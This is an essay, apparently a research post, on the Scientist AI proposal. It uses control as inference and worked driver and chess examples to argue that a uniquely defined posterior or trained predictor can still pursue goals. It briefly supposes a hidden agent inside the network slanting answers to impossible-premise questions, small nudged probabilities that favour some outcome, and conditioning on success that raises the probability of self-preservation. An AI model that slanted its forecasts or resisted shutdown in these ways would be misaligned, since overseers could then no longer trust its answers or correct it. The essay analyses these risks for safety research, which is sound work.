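# How a uniquely defined posterior can encode goals: prior, conditioning event and temperature

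## What makes a posterior unique, and what would count as a goal in it

A posterior is the probability distribution that someone holds after taking an event as given. Bayes' rule uniquely determines it from the prior, the distribution they held beforehand, so two people who share a prior and condition on the same event must arrive at the same posterior. Scientists mostly use the rule to reason from effects back to causes. But if the event taken as given is a success that an agent would like to bring about, the rule can also describe the agent choosing what to do. A line of work in machine learning called control as inference uses it this way.

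This double use bears on Scientist AI, a proposal for safe AI that Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Montréal, LawZero, is developing to give answers "unbiased by goals of its own" (LawZero, 2026). Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. Its designers want to train it to approximate a posterior over statements about the world. Part of the case for the design has been that a unique posterior leaves no freedom in the Predictor's answers, and so no room for a goal. Judging that argument requires being clear about what is unique and what it would mean to find a goal in a probability distribution.

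### From prior to posterior

A driver delivering a parcel takes the main road with probability 0.9 and a shortcut with probability 0.1. The parcel arrives on time with probability 0.2 by the main road and 0.8 by the shortcut. The tires get muddy with probability 0.1 on the main road and 0.6 on the shortcut. A colleague later notices mud on the tires and tries to infer which road the driver took.

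The prior is the pair 0.9 and 0.1. The conditioning event, which the colleague takes as given, is the mud. The likelihood of each road is the probability of mud if the driver took that road, 0.1 for the main road and 0.6 for the shortcut. Likelihoods need not sum to one, since each assumes a different hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the update into three steps: setting the probability of every possibility that the event rules out to zero, multiplying the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one, and adding up the results.

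| Road | Tires | Before | After seeing mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | muddy | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6 |
| Main road | clean | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |
| Shortcut | muddy | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4 |
| Shortcut | clean | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0 |

The mud has raised the shortcut from 0.1 to 0.4. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and a conditioning event E,

P(h | E) = P(h) × P(E | h) / P(E),

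where P(E) is the total probability of the event over all hypotheses, 0.15 in this case. Rescaling by a common factor keeps the proportions among the survivors: muddy tires from the main road were one and a half times as probable as muddy tires from the shortcut before the colleague looked, and they still are. The result is an inference about what the driver did. The trip was over before anyone inspected the tires, and the 0.4 describes the colleague's information about it.

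### Why there is only one answer

Myrvold (2014) gives the reason in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*. A conditional probability must satisfy P(A and C) = P(A | C) × P(C). If P(C) is above zero, dividing by it gives a single value for P(A | C). In the muddy tires example, 0.06 = P(shortcut | mud) × 0.15, so P(shortcut | mud) must be 0.4.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for Scientist AI. It writes P_0 for the prior, D_n for a fixed dataset of n observations, and P_n for the posterior that results from conditioning P_0 on D_n. When someone asks the system how probable a statement y is given a context x, the answer is P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), which is uniquely defined whenever the prior gives x and D_n together a probability above zero. The conditioning event therefore combines the dataset with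 whatever the person asking puts into the context, which need not be something anyone has observed. Philosophers speak of the credence one has in a claim on the supposition that another is true, and the division that defines conditional probability is the same for a supposition as for an observation.

The posterior's uniqueness is also relative to the prior. A colleague who initially thought the two roads equally likely would see the same mud and put the shortcut at 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. Both colleagues' answers are consistent with Bayes' rule. Which priors are reasonable is an old dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, for instance by spreading probability evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. Even among coherent priors, the choice can determine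 whether a hundred black ravens should make one more confident that the next raven will be black. The posterior is therefore unique only once someone has supplied a prior and an event, and its uniqueness implies nothing about where those came from.

When the event C has probability zero, the posterior is not unique. P(A and C) is then also zero, so the equation becomes 0 = P(A | C) × 0, which any value satisfies. This hardly matters for impossible events, but it matters more for continuous quantities, where possible events can have probability zero. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the surface of a perfectly round earth, it lies exactly on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles, and we want the probability that it is nearer to the equator than to a pole. Half of the circle's length is nearer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But about 0.707 of the earth's surface is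 nearer to the equator, and every point of that surface lies on some meridian, which suggests 0.707. Myrvold insists that the set-up determines neither answer. Requiring the conditional probabilities to respect the rotations of the sphere gives 1/2, but that requirement is an added choice. Easwaran (2019), in *Conditional Probabilities*, distinguishes two main families of competing mathematical accounts of such cases, while Myrvold thinks these probabilities are mostly more trouble than they are worth.

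Scientist AI avoids most of this because its questions and records consist of true-or-false statements, and a finite list of those can easily have positive probability. But if a question supposes something that the dataset rules out, the posterior is undefined. Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor as a function that returns a number strictly between 0 and 1 for every question in its range, so it would presumably return one here too, and neither the prior nor the data would determine that number.

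### What would count as a goal

The mud raised the probability of the shortcut from 0.1 to 0.4, and the shortcut is also the road by which parcels arrive on time. The update was not aimed at punctuality, though someone who saw only these probabilities and the on-time rates might suspect it was. A usable definition of a goal has to explain why it wasn't.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for how probable each action is in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. The paper has a good example of mistaking an effect for a goal. A rock of just the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, but we wouldn't say the rock was trying to reduce it, because the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider. In contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize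 profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

One example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these become 0.3 for right and 0.7 for left, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left once it learns of the change.

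This suggests a simple test for any distribution over two actions, the swap test. We exchange the actions' consequences, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the distribution shifts to match. Goal pursuit can then mean that a distribution favors actions that make some outcome more likely, and shifts accordingly when the actions' consequences are swapped. Favoring is a matter of degree and needs a baseline, usually the prior, so a favored action can gain probability relative to that baseline and still be the less probable of the two. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly counts selecting actions for their consequences and adapting to new circumstances as core features of goal-directedness.

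In the driver example, suppose we swap the on-time rates, so that the main road delivers on time with probability 0.8 and the shortcut with probability 0.2, and keep the prior and the mud rates the same. The posterior probability of the shortcut, given mud, is still 0.4, because the calculation doesn't use the on-time rates. Even if we include them, and assume that mud and punctuality are independent given the road, the 0.06 for "shortcut and muddy" splits into 0.048 for on-time parcels and 0.012 for late ones before the swap, and 0.012 and 0.048 after it, which sums to 0.06 either way. By the swap test, then, punctuality is not a goal in the colleague's inference, and the shortcut gained probability for the same sort of reason that the rock fits the pipe.

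The swap does change the forecast. Given mud, the probability that the parcel arrived on time is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44 before the swap and 0.56 after it. A posterior's predictions about outcomes can thus be fully sensitive to the consequences of actions while the probabilities of the actions themselves stay the same. Bengio and colleagues build their design on a similar distinction, between honestly predicting what agents do and what their actions lead to, and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes.

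The test must hold the prior fixed. A real driver who learned that the roads had traded places might well change habits, and a good forecaster would then change the 0.9 and the 0.1 to match. The distribution would then follow the swap because it describes somebody who cares about being on time. With the prior held fixed, the test measures only what the update has added.

Other definitions would do worse at this job. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. For each level of success that an agent with this utility could attain, it models the agent's behavior as the most random policy that attains that level. The measure of a policy is how well the best of these models predicts it. This has the advantage of covering incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. But the measure is based on a policy in one environment, so a 0.4 that came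 from mud and a 0.4 that somebody picked for the sake of punctuality would receive the same score. Kenton and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier proposal, which identifies agents by whether an objective allows a shorter description of their behavior. They object that this test is based only on what a system actually does, and may count the rock as an agent.

The swap test concerns behavior and leaves open whether a system wants anything. A formula on paper could pass if it took the on-time rates as inputs and gave more weight to the faster road. A person who longs to be punctual would fail if they hadn't heard about the swap. For safety, the behavioral question is more pressing, because a distribution that reliably favors whichever route leads to some outcome can do harm whether or not it involves any desire.

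### The exact posterior and the trained network

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what gets the chance to respond to the swap. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater has been rewired to cool the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent by their definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the frozen policy generally does not.

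The problem hardly arises with an exact posterior, because one can recalculate it from the new inputs. But for a trained network, one can either describe the swapped roads in the question or train a new network on data from a world where the roads are swapped, and these two experiments may give different results.

The exact posterior P_n and the trained Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues write as Q, also differ for the more basic reason that nobody can compute P_n in general. They call P_n an idealized and intractable target, which Q approaches only as far as computing power and the limits of the model allow. They require a training objective that is zero when Q equals P_n and positive everywhere else, so the target is unique. But many networks come close to it, and training will stop at one of them. Bengio and colleagues concede that in practice Q will never exactly represent a coherent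 probability distribution. For example, it might give the shortcut a probability of 0.43 and the main road 0.6, which add up to more than 1.

Most errors of this kind would be harmless noise. But a network given information about the mud and the on-time rates might assign the shortcut a probability of 0.55 when the shortcut is the punctual road and 0.25 when the main road is. The exact answer is 0.4 in both cases, so the network overestimates the probability of the punctual road each time. This is goal pursuit by the definition above, and the uniqueness of the posterior the network was meant to approximate does not prevent it.

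## The case that a unique posterior leaves no room for goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents that leading AI companies are building. Its world model generates theories that would explain the available observations and weights them by posterior probability. Its inference machine, the forerunner of the Predictor, takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. They argue that the system could be highly intelligent without having goals, partly because each question has only one correct answer.

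### What makes an agent dangerous

The proposal identifies three properties of agents, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment. Bengio and colleagues describe this as breaking a symmetry, because a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, while an ordinary classifier, which learns to give high probability to the labels it observes, has no such preference. But they think a classifier does have one if it artificially gives one class twice the weight of another.

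Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two, for redundancy. Uniqueness is mainly a limit on affordances. They write that the system "does not have degrees of freedom in its choice of output", because its output must be the best possible estimate of a conditional probability. To prevent goal-directedness, they rely on the design of the training process and on guardrails for questions that would otherwise have several acceptable answers.

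### One right answer to each question

The world model weights each theory by its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it, and the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe the theory. The right answer to a question is then the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Nobody can list all the theories, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues propose training objectives, such as those for generative flow networks, that reach their global optimum only when the network returns exactly the desired probability. The world model can generate as much synthetic training data as the available computing power can process, so more computing power should bring the network closer to the right answers even without new observations. Bengio and colleagues say that current language models, by contrast, become more prone to deception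 with more computing power.

Bengio and colleagues treat questions with impossible premises, for which the posterior is undefined, as a safety problem. Any answer to such a question satisfies the training objective, so a hidden agent inside the network could give whichever answer suited it. They propose a guardrail to detect and reject such questions. It could also reject questions whose premises have a very small probability, where numerical instability might create similar loopholes.

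Bengio and colleagues recognize another gap, which arises when a prediction affects what it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, while a forecast that it will survive can keep depositors calm. Either forecast would come true if published, so accuracy doesn't decide between them. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. This restores a single answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the guardrail, because a system that knows how people use it may assign that premise a very low probability. They acknowledge that the original problem would return if the hypothetical flatly contradicted the training data, and they suggest having a second instance of Scientist AI check whether releasing the answer could do harm.

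### The argument step by step

The proposal contains no formal version of the argument, but one can reconstruct it like this:

1. A system can use its answers to pursue a goal only if it has a choice among answers.
2. The prior and the data determine exactly one correct probability for every question whose premises are possible.
3. The training objective reaches its optimum only when the system returns that probability for every such question.
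4. Guardrails reject all other questions.
5. So at the optimum, the system never has a choice among answers (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So at the optimum, the system cannot use its answers to pursue a goal (from 1 and 5).

This argument has real strength. An assistant asked to recommend a road in a paragraph could write hundreds of equally good answers. If it favored the main road, it could choose one that makes that road sound pleasant without making its answer any worse. A system that must give the probability of the shortcut given muddy tires doesn't have that choice. The right answer is 0.4, and a system that aimed to make people doubt the shortcut would have to return a lower number. Because only one answer is correct, any aim has to show up as error, which training penalizes.

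How heavily it does so depends on the size of the error. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, answering q when the correct probability is p costs, on average,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

more than answering correctly. This is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are equal. Answering 0.3 instead of 0.4 costs about 0.023, but answering 0.39 costs only about 0.0002. A nudge one tenth the size is roughly a hundred times cheaper, so training that stops short of the optimum could easily leave small nudges in place.

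Bengio and colleagues also give three reasons to expect the system not to pursue goals that could hold even if the six-step argument from uniqueness failed. First, they would train the system on a fixed dataset, with an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world, so training would never reward an answer for its effects. Second, the system would keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan over time. Third, they expect the prior to count against theories with hidden agendas, because an agenda takes extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits divide a theory's prior probability by 1,024.

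### A unique rule can still have a preference

I think the argument fails at premise 1. Uniqueness means only that exactly one function from questions to answers is correct, which leaves open what that function is like.

The proposal's own example of a classifier with a preference shows the problem. Suppose we train a classifier to infer the road from muddy tires, but count every trip by the shortcut twice. If the true probability of the shortcut is p, the average penalty for answering q is proportional to

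−2p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its only minimum is at q = 2p/(1 + p). For p = 0.4, that is about 0.57. The optimum is as unique as it was before, and a classifier that reaches it has no discretion, yet by the standard of Bengio and colleagues it has a preference. In fact, 0.57 is also an exact posterior, for somebody whose prior odds on the shortcut were twice as high.

This preference doesn't respond to consequences, so the swap test wouldn't count it as goal pursuit. But the test would count the following example from chess. Suppose we rank the legal moves in each position by the probability of winning after them, and break ties alphabetically. Every position then has exactly one top move, so the function that returns it has no freedom. It still favors winning, and if we changed the rules so that delivering checkmate lost the game, it would return different moves. The only arbitrary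 choice came earlier, when someone decided that winning should count as success. In control as inference, the posteriors used to describe planning are likewise both unique and directed at a goal.

A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the forum post that announced the proposal, also used chess to question the line between agents and non-agents. A network that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone labels its outputs "moves", though nothing in the network has changed. The best reply in the thread is that an agent's outputs depend on how people will respond to them, because if people would respond differently, the agent would need different outputs to bring about the same result. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, selects its answers by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on what anyone does with the answers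 (leaving aside self-fulfilling predictions).

That is a good reply, and similar to the swap test, but it relies on what the criterion is, not on how many answers satisfy it. A system that always gave the one answer most likely to raise a certain company's share price would have as little discretion as a system that always gave the true one. The six-step argument therefore also needs the premise that the function picked out by the prior, the data and the question doesn't itself favor some outcome.

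### Several theories that fit the same data

Another objection in the same thread is that even with a unique posterior, the system is free to fill in what we don't know. Several world models might fit the data, each giving a fully consistent set of answers. A sufficiently intelligent system could pick the one it preferred, and we might never notice.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post, gives a reason to expect such cases. When two things are correlated, either might cause the other, or something else might cause both, and more data of the same kind won't settle which without causal assumptions or actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. People could also run experiments that Scientist AI suggests and add the results to the data. Some ambiguity will still remain, and in their 2026 paper Bengio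 and colleagues accept that some causal models in their framework cannot be distinguished.

The best answer to the objection is that an exact posterior weights every theory by its probability instead of picking one. Bengio and colleagues present this as a safety advantage over ordinary training, which can settle on any of several equally good explanations. Suppose theories A and B fit the data equally well, but a proposed action has a 0.9 probability of causing harm according to A and 0.1 according to B. If the theories have equal weight, the posterior probability of harm is 0.5, even if it would be convenient for someone to believe B.

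But data that fit A and B equally well don't change the ratio of their weights, so the prior sets it. In the proposal, that ratio depends on how many bits it takes to describe each theory in some chosen language. If A is three bits shorter than B, it gets eight times the weight, and the probability of harm is about 0.81. If B is three bits shorter in another language, the probability is about 0.19. Both answers are unique given their priors, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the action in the first language and allow it in the second. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and don't try to settle it.

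The commenter's worry also applies, in roughly its original form, to a trained network. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. Analogies with known mountains help, but they can't guarantee that the search has found every one. A network will put the probability of harm at 0.9 if it has found A but missed B, and at 0.1 if it has found B but missed A. The prior and the data don't determine which of these happens. Giving the system every theory that scientists have proposed would help, but not with theories that nobody has thought of yet.

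### Where the guarantee stops

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes the proposal for depending on conditions that its mathematics cannot enforce. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, automatically rejected the post under its rule against text produced with language models, but the argument deserves an answer regardless of how it was written.

The post starts from an earlier theorem by Bengio and co-authors about a guardrail that blocks an action if the most cautious of the plausible theories gives it too high a probability of harm. This guardrail might block the action above in both languages, provided A still counted as plausible. The theorem's bound on the true probability of harm holds with high probability, but only if the prior gives the true theory positive weight. According to the post, checking this condition for a system with open-ended uses amounts to checking that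 its model of the world is adequate, which is the same safety problem the guardrail was meant to solve.

One reply is to make the set of theories so broad that the true one is unlikely to be left out. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues does this by allowing theories of unrestricted length in natural language, mathematics and computer code. Another reply is that this criticism is about accuracy. A posterior that leaves out the true theory may give dangerously wrong answers, but its errors need not favor any particular outcome.

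The criticism of the non-agency claim is harder to answer. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that the claim covers only the predictor, and that no theorem about training can stop people from adding scaffolding, the surrounding code that turns a model's answers into actions. Very little is needed. A driver could ask for the probability that the parcel arrives on time by each road, get 0.2 for the main road and 0.8 for the shortcut, and take the shortcut. If the on-time rates were swapped, the answers would change and the driver would take the main road. The driver and predictor together pursue punctuality, even though every answer is an honest forecast.

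Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and then doing it. They proposed using Scientist AI itself as a guardrail against this, together with legislation and treaties. Bengio has since said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his communication of the non-agentic claim "could have been better", and that he now wants to use the predictor to build a safe agent. The agent would choose actions by asking the predictor how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. This answers the scaffolding objection by making the scaffolding part of the plan, but it also makes the predictor's errors more dangerous. If its probabilities were slightly too high for actions that led to some other outcome, the agent would pursue that outcome too.

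## The counterexample from control as inference

The six-step argument from uniqueness depends on the assumption that a system can use its answers to pursue a goal only if it can choose among them. The chess example counts against this, but a defender of Scientist AI could reply that ranking moves is nothing like computing a Bayesian posterior. That reply doesn't apply to control as inference, where the rule for choosing actions is itself a Bayesian posterior.

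### Where the idea came from

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the idea back to Rudolf Kalman. In 1960 Kalman described how an algorithm for estimating a system's path from noisy measurements could also be used to steer the system, if its dynamics were linear and its costs quadratic. In 2003 Hagai Attias used methods from hidden Markov models for planning. These models are normally used to infer an unseen sequence, such as the words spoken in a recording. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits Attias with introducing planning as inference, and Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey with extending it in 2006.

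Others derived the connection between control and inference in different ways. Emanuel Todorov studied problems in which the agent in effect picks the next state directly, which makes them much easier to solve. Bert Kappen worked in continuous time, and Toussaint adapted an approximate inference algorithm for planning. Brian Ziebart used the connection in reverse, to infer from people's behavior what rewards they were seeking. Levine finds that the derivations differ but share a basic framework.

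*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts the "inference culture" of economics, where the aim is to understand the world, with the "control culture" of reinforcement learning, where the aim is to act in it. Control as inference uses one calculation for both.

### Levine's construction

Levine starts with a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the first time step to the last. At step t the world is in state s_t, the agent takes action a_t, and the next state depends on both. If the agent draws its actions from a prior policy p(a | s), the probability of a whole trajectory τ is

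p(τ) = p(s_1) × ∏ p(a_t | s_t) × p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where ∏ stands for the product over all time steps. Levine makes the prior policy uniform for simplicity, while *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it out explicitly, which suits a driver with habits.

So far, the model has no notion of better or worse. Levine supplies one by adding a yes/no variable O_t at each step, the optimality variable, and setting

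p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)),

where r is the reward. A reward of 0 makes "yes" certain, and a reward of −1 gives it a probability of about 0.37. Positive rewards would give probabilities above 1, but this is easy to fix. If the rewards have a maximum, we can subtract it from all of them, and the later rescaling cancels the change. Levine admits that the exponential may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice", but it has a useful property: multiplying the probabilities of "yes" at each step adds up the rewards.

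The next move is to take "yes" at every step as the conditioning event. Bayes' rule then gives

p(τ | O_1 = 1, …, O_T = 1) = p(τ) × exp(r_1 + … + r_T) / Z,

where r_t is the reward at step t and Z, the normalizer, is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. If the prior policy is uniform and nothing happens by chance, the most probable trajectory in this posterior is the one with the highest total reward. Finding it is ordinary planning.

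An agent that has to act one step at a time needs a policy instead of a whole trajectory. Levine obtains it by working backward from the end. Let m_t(s, a) be the probability of "yes" at every step from t onward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the prior policy after that. At the last step this is simply exp(r(s, a)). At earlier steps it is

m_t(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × m_{t+1}(s′),

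where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and m_{t+1}(s′) averages m_{t+1}(s′, a′) over the actions a′ of the prior policy. Levine calls these quantities backward messages, because each step passes information about the future to the step before it. The policy follows by Bayes' rule, with the message as the likelihood:

p(a | s, "yes" from t onward) = p(a | s) × m_t(s, a) / m_t(s).

The logarithms of the messages behave much like value functions in reinforcement learning, which estimate how much reward an agent can expect from a given point onward.

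### The driver who wants to be on time

The delivery driver makes only one choice, so the construction has a single step. Let the reward for each road be r = log P(on time | road), which is about −1.61 for the main road and −0.22 for the shortcut. Exponentiating these rewards recovers the on-time probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, so conditioning on O = 1 is the same as conditioning on the parcel arriving on time.

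| Road | Prior | Prior × on-time rate | Posterior | Posterior after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.692 | 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973 |
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.308 | 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027 |

If a colleague hears that the parcel arrived on time, 0.308 is the right probability that the driver took the shortcut. But the driver can also use the posterior to choose a road. If the driver picks a road at random each morning with the posterior probabilities, the on-time rate is 0.692 × 0.2 + 0.308 × 0.8 = 0.385, up from 0.26 under the old habits.

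This posterior also changes under the swap test. If the two roads exchange their on-time rates, the probability of the shortcut falls from 0.308 to 0.027, whereas the posterior given mud stayed at 0.4. A driver who samples from the on-time posterior takes the more punctual road more often than under the prior, and the favored road switches when the rates do. This is goal pursuit as defined earlier, although the driver still takes the main road on most days.

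*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that a policy obtained by conditioning on success never has a lower success rate than the original policy. For a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the success rates across actions divided by the square of their mean. In the driver's case that is 0.0324 / 0.0676, or about 47.9%, which matches the rise from 0.26 to 0.385.

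Russo also shows that conditioning on success solves an optimization problem. Of all the ways the driver could divide trips between the two roads while staying within a certain distance of the old habits, the posterior results in the most on-time deliveries. The distance is measured by the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes heavy use of actions that used to be rare. Maximizing punctuality within that limit would give the same 0.308.

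The agent can also pursue the goal only weakly. In Russo's example, one option succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, and the agent initially picks each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the probability of picking the better option only from 0.5 to 0.505, because success is very weak evidence of which option the agent picked. Always picking the better option would increase the success rate a hundred times as much.

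### Steps toward a goal

When there is more than one decision, a posterior can also favor actions that are useful only because of what they lead to. Suppose the driver first decides whether to leave early, and does so half the time. After an early start, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.6 by the main road and 0.9 by the shortcut. After a late start, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, as before. Leaving early earns no reward of its own.

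The backward messages are 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 for an early start and 0.26 for a late one. Conditioning on punctuality therefore gives an early start the probability

0.5 × 0.63 / (0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.26) = 0.71.

The probability of an early start has risen from 0.5 to 0.71 entirely because of what an early start makes likely later. The choice of road changes too. The shortcut has probability 0.09 / 0.63, or about 0.14, after an early start and 0.31 after a late one, because a driver with time to spare has less need of it.

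This matters for safety because some steps help with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that goal-directed systems therefore tend to acquire subgoals such as self-preservation and power-seeking. If staying switched on made success more likely, conditioning on success would raise the probability of staying switched on, just as it raised the probability of leaving early.

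### Every reward has its own posterior

Nothing in the calculation depended on punctuality being a sensible thing to want. For any reward function r over the available actions, the posterior is

p(a) × exp(r(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(a) × exp(r(a)).

As long as Z is finite and above zero, the division has exactly one result. If we give the driver a constant reward, or reverse the sign of the original reward, the posterior is still unique.

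| Reward | Weight on main road | Weight on shortcut | Posterior for shortcut | On-time rate if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log P(on time) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.308 | 0.385 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| −log P(on time), shifted to a maximum of 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.216 |

The constant reward multiplies the probabilities of both roads by the same factor, so the posterior equals the prior, even if the roads swap their on-time rates. The reversed reward produces a driver who tries to be late. With this reward, the posterior probability of the shortcut is 0.027, the same as if we had conditioned on the parcel arriving late. If the roads swap their on-time rates, it rises to 0.308, because the shortcut is then the slow road.

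So there is one posterior for a goal, one for the opposite goal, and one for no goal. If we knew only that a system computes a unique posterior, we couldn't tell which row of the table it belonged to. Dividing the rewards by a temperature would make the preference stronger or weaker, but each temperature would still give one posterior.

The requirement on Z excludes some cases. Z is zero if every action with positive prior probability is certain to fail, and the posterior is then undefined, as it is for any impossible premise. Z can be infinite if there are infinitely many options and rewards grow too quickly. For example, if option n has prior probability 1/2^n and reward n, each term of the sum is about 1.36 times the one before, so the sum is infinite. But a finite list of options with finite rewards always has exactly one posterior, whatever the rewards are for.

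In the driver example, exp(r) is the probability of an ordinary event, so the result can be called a posterior. The objection that exp(r) is only a relabeled reward doesn't apply here, though it may apply in other cases.

### Training a network on the planning posterior

The argument from uniqueness also relied on a training objective with a single optimum. A network that learns to plan can have one too.

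Russo points out that the success-conditioned policy minimizes the usual loss for predicting the next action, computed on successful trajectories alone. If 260 of 1,000 recorded trips were on time, 180 by the main road and 80 by the shortcut, we can discard the late trips and train a classifier to predict which road was taken on the rest. The loss has a single minimum, where the predicted probability of the shortcut is 80/260, which is 0.308 again. If the driver lets this classifier pick the road, parcels arrive on time more often.

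In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared Scientist AI to "a log-likelihood classifier", which they considered not goal-directed because it doesn't act to bring about a preferred state. The road classifier is a log-likelihood classifier. Its dataset is fixed, its objective doesn't depend on the effects of its answers, and its optimal answers are uniquely determined. The preference for punctuality came from whoever removed the late trips from the dataset. While nobody uses the classifier, it changes nothing in the world, so Bengio and colleagues could fairly say that it doesn't act. But in that case only the lack of use keeps it from pursuing punctuality, and the uniqueness of its answers contributes nothing.

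Companies already train language models this way. As Russo describes, they sample many responses, keep those that score well, and train the model to imitate them. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. If the training worked perfectly, the new model would be the posterior obtained by conditioning the old model on a high score.

The connection extends to much of reinforcement learning. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, classify its main algorithms by how they approximate the posterior over actions given optimality. Planning algorithms typically compute this posterior anew for each situation. Other methods amortize the computation by training a network to map each situation directly to an answer. Scientist AI's Predictor is also a network that amortizes a posterior, so even its method of computation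 doesn't distinguish it from these reinforcement learning methods.

The algorithms also use different definitions of success. The cross-entropy method gives a likelihood of 1 to trajectories whose total reward exceeds a threshold and 0 to all others, while another method uses the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Each definition gives a different posterior. Millidge and colleagues also describe approximating the posterior with a set of weighted samples, citing a 2018 paper that Yoshua Bengio co-authored.

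### Lucky gambles

In the driver example, the reward depends only on the road. When rewards depend on chance, exact conditioning changes the probabilities of actions, as intended, but also the probabilities of the world's responses to them. This side effect complicates the comparison with planning.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 2 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The prior gives each option probability 0.5. The gamble is worth only 1 on average, so an agent that cares about average reward should take the sure 2. The weights under exact conditioning are

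- sure reward: exp(2) = 7.4
- gamble: 0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9 × exp(0) = 2,203.5

and the posterior therefore picks the gamble 99.7% of the time. It also implies that, if the agent gambled, the gamble paid off with probability above 0.999, although its real chance is 0.1.

This posterior is a sensible inference about the past. If we subtract 10 from every reward so that the weights are probabilities, "yes" has a probability of about 0.1 for the gamble and about 0.0003 for the sure reward. Someone who learns that the answer was "yes" should therefore conclude that the agent almost certainly gambled and won. But the posterior is a bad way to decide what to do. An agent that followed it would earn about 1.0 on average, less than the 1.5 it would earn by tossing a coin between the two options.

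Levine attributes the problem to an assumption that the agent can partly control the world's dynamics as well as its own actions. In the backward calculation, exact conditioning values an uncertain future at log E[exp(reward)], where E is the average over outcomes. One very good outcome can dominate that average even if it is unlikely. This gives the gamble a value of 7.7, compared with 2 for the sure reward. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes the same bias toward trajectories in which chance events deliver the goal.

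This is consistent with Russo's theorem that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. Success in the theorem means "yes", and the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.05 to 0.10. That probability is the average of exp(reward), which the rare payoff of 10 dominates, so it can rise even when average reward doesn't. Still, the agent can't expect to succeed as often as the cases it imitates. Every trip in the driver's on-time record was punctual, but copying the roads from that record makes only 38.5% of future trips punctual.

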